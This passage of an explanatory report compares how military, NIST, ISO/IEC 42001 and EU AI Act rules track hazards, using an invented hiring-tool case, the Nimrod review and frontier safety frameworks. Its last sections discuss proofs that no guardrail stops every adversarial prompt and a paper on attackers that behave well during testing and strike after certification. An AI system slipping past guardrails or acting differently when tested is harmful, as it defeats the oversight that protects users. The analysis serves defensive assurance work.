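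A large provider with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the *lower* amount, and the Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Providers of the most advanced ones must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from those models. Most of these providers have signed a code of practice for doing so, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. If the software company builds its ranking tool on a general-purpose model, Article 9 applies to the tool,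 and the company and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

### The draft standard prEN 18228

Article 9 requires documentation but leaves its form to the provider, though a provider could hardly show that it had judged the residual risk of each hazard without listing the hazards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are filling in the detail with a draft standard, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which they sent out for comment in May. Once the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

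The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, had found the existing ISO standards insufficient for Article 9. Those standards cover risks to an organisation's objectives, while Article 9 concerns harm to people from a particular system. CEN and CENELEC therefore exclude risks "faced by organizations" from the draft standard's scope. For the ranking tool, the draft covers a wrongful rejection but not the lawsuit that follows.

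#### From hazard to harm

The draft divides the path to an injury or a rights violation into a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. In the ranking tool, the hazard is the model's learned penalty for career gaps. The risk scenario might be an employer using the tool to draw up a shortlist. The hazardous situation occurs when a parent returning to work applies and is exposed to the penalty, and the harm is the unfair rejection.

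Separating these stages helps a team see where a measure would work. Retraining can remove the hazard, whereas a recruiter who reads every application may prevent the harm without removing the hazard.

The draft defines harm to include any interference with a fundamental right, even if the victim loses nothing and never learns of it. Its example is covert surveillance. Damage to property or the environment counts only if it can lead to injury or to such interference, so the draft is narrower than the US military standard on that point.

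#### The likeness to medical devices

The draft from CEN and CENELEC defines the "risk management file" as the records and other documents that risk management produces, including the test plan. The definition comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The file resembles a hazard log because ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to make each hazard traceable through it, from the analysis to the measures taken, the evidence that they work and the assessment of the residual risk.

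The draft also follows the sequence of ISO 14971, from risk analysis through evaluation and control to the overall residual risk and a final review. After release, the provider collects information, reviews it and takes action, again under nearly the same headings as the standard's. The main addition is fundamental rights. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems*, from the German engineering association VDE, describes the Act as extending the traditional focus on physical safety to include these rights.

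The draft has no heading that matches ISO 14971's benefit-risk analysis. Under ISO 14971, if a medical device's residual risk is too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may do this analysis and accept the risk if the benefits to patients outweigh it. There is some reason for the omission, because it is easier to weigh benefits to patients against risks to the same patients than to weigh an employer's saved time against an applicant's lost chance of a job. But the omission leaves providers without a set procedure for weighing benefits against risks, which Schuett thinks they must do.

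#### Acceptability criteria

Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk by reference to the current values of society and describes consulting affected people as useful for setting the criteria. One provider could still allow the career-gap penalty in 52% of test pairs while a competitor allowed it in 55%. Following the standard would be good evidence that both had used a proper process, but it wouldn't show which threshold was right.

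The draft distinguishes qualified rights, where the law sometimes permits interference, from absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. A provider therefore can't set a tolerable rate of violations for absolute rights.

#### The enquiry

National standards bodies have been collecting comments on the draft. Germany's DIN did so from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, still lists the draft at the enquiry stage and gives a publication date of 30 March 2027. That is later than the end-of-2026 target CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025.

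To save time, the two bodies also decided then to skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry had a positive outcome, and to leave the comments for the next version. An objection that a hospital or trade union raised this autumn may therefore not change the first edition. Providers of hiring tools will be using that edition when Article 9 starts to apply to them, unless a second edition follows within about eight months.

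## How do these systems compare with hazard tracking when a danger changes after release?

In an invented case set in 2028, when Article 9 already applies to hiring tools, the software company releases its ranking tool to employers across the EU. In the last test before release, the tool shortlisted 250 of 1,000 men and 230 of 1,000 similarly qualified women, so the women's rate was 0.92 times the men's. The company wrote down 0.85 as the lowest ratio it would accept. Six months later it updates the model, and employers' figures for the next month show 250 of 1,000 men and 185 of 1,000 women on shortlists, a ratio of 0.74. The ratio has fallen because the new model penalises career gaps more heavily and more women than men have them.

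If men and women had equal chances, a difference that large would occur in fewer than one month in a thousand. A single employer might see 10 of 40 men and 7 of 40 women shortlisted, which could easily be luck. Only someone who pools figures from many employers can see the drop, and in practice that means the company.

### One bad update under four sets of rules

Read strictly, MIL-STD-882E requires nothing here, because losing a chance of a job isn't a mishap. But if a customer's contract counted unfair rejection as a mishap, the company's safety staff would have to be told about the update, and they could reopen the entry on career gaps before the new model reached any employer. They could take a rating from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), in which Khlaaf rates biased output from a language model as "Critical" in severity and "Occasional"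 in likelihood. That combination is a Serious risk on the military standard's risk matrix, so the users' representative would have to agree before the risk could be accepted.

Under the NIST framework, whoever runs the monitoring plan should notice the 0.74 ratio and record it in the incident database. A ratio below the company's own limit is grounds for switching off the tool, and someone should already be responsible for doing so. The company should also tell the people affected. The framework is voluntary, however, and none of the other three sets of rules requires the company to tell rejected applicants.

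If the company follows ISO/IEC 42001, it must repeat its risk and impact assessments when there is a significant change such as this update. Designated managers then approve a treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. An outside auditor may not review this work until the next annual visit, and then only if the company has a certificate that covers the tool.

The AI Act has the strictest time requirements. Once post-market monitoring shows 0.74 against a limit of 0.85, the company can hardly call the residual risk acceptable. It must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool and inform the employers. If the drop amounts to unlawful discrimination, the company must also report it to the authorities within 15 days. Whether it does is a contested legal question, since the company might argue that some jobs justify a penalty for career gaps, and the company has to take a position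 on it before the deadline.

Suppose the company goes back to the old model the same day, retrains the new one and gets a ratio of 0.91 in a fresh test. The table shows how each set of rules applies to this case.

| | MIL-STD-882E, with "mishap" widened by contract | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Article 9 and linked articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Safety staff, who must hear of the software change, or the programme office through reports from the field | Whoever the company names in its monitoring plan | Whoever repeats the assessments after the change | The provider, through post-market monitoring |
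| Which record changes | The hazard's own entry | Incident and change databases, test results, risk response plan | Risk and impact assessments, treatment plan | Risk management documentation, including test results |
| Who must decide | An authority that depends on the level of risk, with the users' representative agreeing to High and Serious risks | Someone the company chooses | Managers the company designates | The provider, which chooses the person |
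| What closes the matter | Evidence that the fix works, plus formal acceptance of the remaining risk | No fixed rule | A recorded correction and acceptance of the residual risk | A test against limits set in advance, and an acceptable residual risk |
| Who outside the firm sees it | The customer, who has access to the log | The people affected, if the company follows the framework | Auditors, if the company wants a certificate | Employers; authorities, if the incident is serious or they ask for the documentation |

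### What a hazard log would add

A year later, a new engineer prepares another update and wants to know what could go wrong. In a hazard log, a single entry links the career-gap penalty to the retraining, the test result of 0.91 and the signature of whoever accepted the remaining risk, so the engineer can see which test to repeat. Under the other three sets of rules, the company may keep the same facts in separate, unconnected records, although the risk management file in the draft European standard may narrow this gap for Article 9.

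MIL-STD-882E also makes the authority to accept a risk depend on how serious the risk is, whereas the other rules let a company choose its own decision-maker. In the army, the users' representative speaks for the soldiers whom the ramp could crush. If the same rule applied to hiring, employers would have a say over the residual risk because their recruiters use the ranking tool, but the applicants it could harm would not. Applicants would therefore need their own representative, perhaps from a trade union or an equality body.

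Closing an entry is harder for AI than for trucks. A pressure-sensitive edge that passes its test will probably still work next month, but a retrained model is in effect a new part, so a ratio of 0.91 for one version is weak evidence about the next. It would be sensible to record the model version in each entry and reopen the entry whenever the version changes. Article 9 requires regular reviews but has no rule for closing or reopening an individual risk.

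The military standard is least useful for harm to rights. Its format can include such hazards, since Khlaaf's severity scale covers discrimination. But discrimination counts as Critical on that scale when it may injure several people physically or mentally, or when the system makes consequential errors about many individuals. One woman's unfair rejection could therefore rank low, although the law protects her as an individual. ISO's impact assessment and Article 9 handle such harm better because they directly cover effects on people's rights.

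### The criticism from system safety

Several system-safety researchers think that AI risk management has adopted their field's terms without its methods. Khlaaf objects that people confuse risk management, a continuous process for all of an organisation's risks, with risk assessment, a systematic way of finding and rating a system's hazards. One of Khlaaf's examples of risk management is a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. A company could follow that process perfectly and still have no method that would have found the career-gap penalty.

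Khlaaf proposes building on MIL-STD-882E, starting by defining an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For the ranking tool, the definition might list the job types and languages it covers and state that a recruiter reads every application. Engineers would then look for hazards within those conditions and at their edges.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that the main mistake is to examine the model alone. A crime-prediction model can pass its fairness tests and still lead to more arrests in neighbourhoods that the police already patrol heavily, and those arrests then become training data for the next model. Dobbe therefore recommends checking whether those who control a system have a goal with safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results,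 and an accurate picture of the process they control. The software company has a limit of 0.85, can restore the old model and collects figures from employers, but it may not know how recruiters use the rankings. If many recruiters stop reading low-ranked applications, the same penalty does more harm.

Dobbe's most serious example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Their risk classification system used illegitimate inputs, and nobody had built in safeguards or considered how a false accusation would affect a family.

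A system's safety depends on more than the reliability of its parts. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) gives the example of aviation, which copes with wrong weather forecasts because live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that the product-safety standards behind the AI Act, with their focus on technical measures, can never be enough. This criticism is only partly fair to Article 9, which also covers foreseeable misuse and the information and training that deployers need. It applies better to Article 9(3), which excludes risks that a provider can't reduce through design or information.

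Company structure can also make it harder to track hazards after release. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies between June and August 2022 for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). The practitioners described unclear responsibilities and teams that assessed a component but lacked the power to act on their findings. They had no rigorous way to identify social and ethical risks after launch unless users, the media or outside auditors reported them. The interviews are more than four years old and mostly reflect large multinationals, so they are weak evidence about practice today.

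*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on military AI, argues that AI developers have replaced established safety standards with their own tests of "capabilities" or "alignment", and so decide for themselves how much risk, including how many deaths, is acceptable. The stakes in hiring are lower, but the company in the invented case also set its own limit of 0.85.

### Can you track hazards without failure data?

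Hazard tracking relies on information that AI developers often lack. An engineer can find out roughly how often a type of valve sticks and look up what the valve is supposed to do in its specification. Khlaaf concedes that nobody can quantify the failures of machine-learning models in this way, and that many established software checks don't carry over to them. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and a general-purpose model has no settled list of uses.

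This is a good reason to distrust the probabilities in a hazard log, as it is for ordinary software, but the log is still useful because people can name a hazard, record the options, test a fix and obtain a signature without knowing a failure rate. The ranking tool also produces so many results each month that its failure data may well be better than the army's data on ramps.

The objection is stronger for rare catastrophes involving general-purpose models, where developers have neither a record of past failures nor a defined use. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. Dobbe suggests that simpler models may make more sense in many safety-critical settings.

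### The Nimrod hazard log

Hazard logs can also fail in the field where they originated. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was escaped fuel igniting on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, and the UK government published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

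Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which a training company reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A hazard could be in both groups, as H73 (the fire risk from the hot pipe) was, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), repeats the 40% but doesn't mention the 30%.

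The fatal hazard was on the list, with an accurate status, before the aircraft took off. BAE Systems didn't tell its customer how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The Ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway, and very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed.

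A rule against flying with open hazards might have stopped the original sign-off, but the later "Tolerable" rating would have formally satisfied it. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. The review recommended shorter ones, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. It also found that auditors tended to examine the process and not the substance. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 could easily have the same weakness.

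In the speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) complained that the Ministry of Defence's organisation, rules and safety processes were so complex that it was hard to tell who was accountable. He also criticised the large number of safety committees, but a committee can still be useful if it has a narrow job. The Ministry's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes the log as a "live document" and has a project safety committee regularly review outstanding issues to make sure staff complete the actions.

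### Do AI developers keep their records current?

A well-written plan doesn't guarantee that a developer will maintain it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks that developers of advanced models have written for managing severe risks. One framework scored 0% both for setting numerical targets for the safeguards on a released model and for defining how the developer would assure itself that risks were under control. It scored 25% for using risk modelling to show that its thresholds would keep risk at a tolerable level.

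These scores measure documents, so a developer could get a perfect score with a register that nobody has opened for a year, or a low score despite keeping careful internal logs. To find out whether a developer keeps its register up to date, an assessor would have to compare the dates of model updates with the dates of log entries and then check whether anyone had repeated the relevant tests, but published frameworks don't contain that information.

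### Does NIST's proof support continuous updating?

In the invented case, the danger came from the company's own update. Attackers can also make a system unsafe after it has passed its tests. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced that a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev supports a move from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. The proof appeared in a journal article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), and Vassilev's 2025 preprint sets out the steps.

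Vassilev assumes that attackers act through prompts, that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. The guardrails work as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument adapts a 1974 result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Pick a large number, such as one million. Only finitely many programs are up to a million bits long, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Some forbidden prompts are therefore too complex for any of these programs to print.
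2. Suppose the checker could verify, for one particular prompt, that this is true.
3. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it finds such a case, and prints the prompt.
4. That program would be short. It needs about 20 bits to state the number one million, plus a fixed amount of code, say 50,000 bits.
5. A program of about 50,020 bits would then print a prompt that no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement.

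Vassilev concludes that the checker can't verify some true statements about forbidden prompts. But these statements are about how long a program must be to print a prompt, and a guardrail can block a dangerous prompt without knowing that length. Vassilev also concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof doesn't establish this. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would be a counterexample, although it would be useless.

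A further theorem is meant to cover real systems, which limit the length of prompts. With a limit, a complete list of forbidden prompts would in principle be a perfect guardrail, but Vassilev notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through all the possible prompts.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more careful result about a model's outputs. If a model can produce any finite text, a guardrail can block everything forbidden and nothing else only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. A ban on a fixed list of phrases meets this condition, but a general ban on programs that would do something harmful when run doesn't. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so an imperfect guardrail may still be good enough for ordinary use. Amer and colleagues recommend that such policies state a tolerated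 error rate, the expected use and type of attacker, and who reviews the mistakes.

Neither proof shows that continuous updating works. An updated guardrail is still a finite set of rules, so Vassilev's theorem still applies to it. Vassilev writes only that adding newly discovered attacks to the rules "may be effective". The stronger argument for updating is practical. A prompt that defeats one company's system often works on others, so finding and blocking it early makes attacks more expensive. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly and preparing to recover quickly, to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

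*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives more direct support for monitoring after release. An attacker could leave a system alone during testing, then strike after the testers have issued a certificate they can't revoke. A limited period of testing can't rule out such an attacker, because the test data look exactly as they would without one. Continued monitoring can limit the damage, but the mathematical guarantee holds only if the monitors receive trustworthy data and the system shuts down permanently at the first alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover irreversible harm before the alarm.
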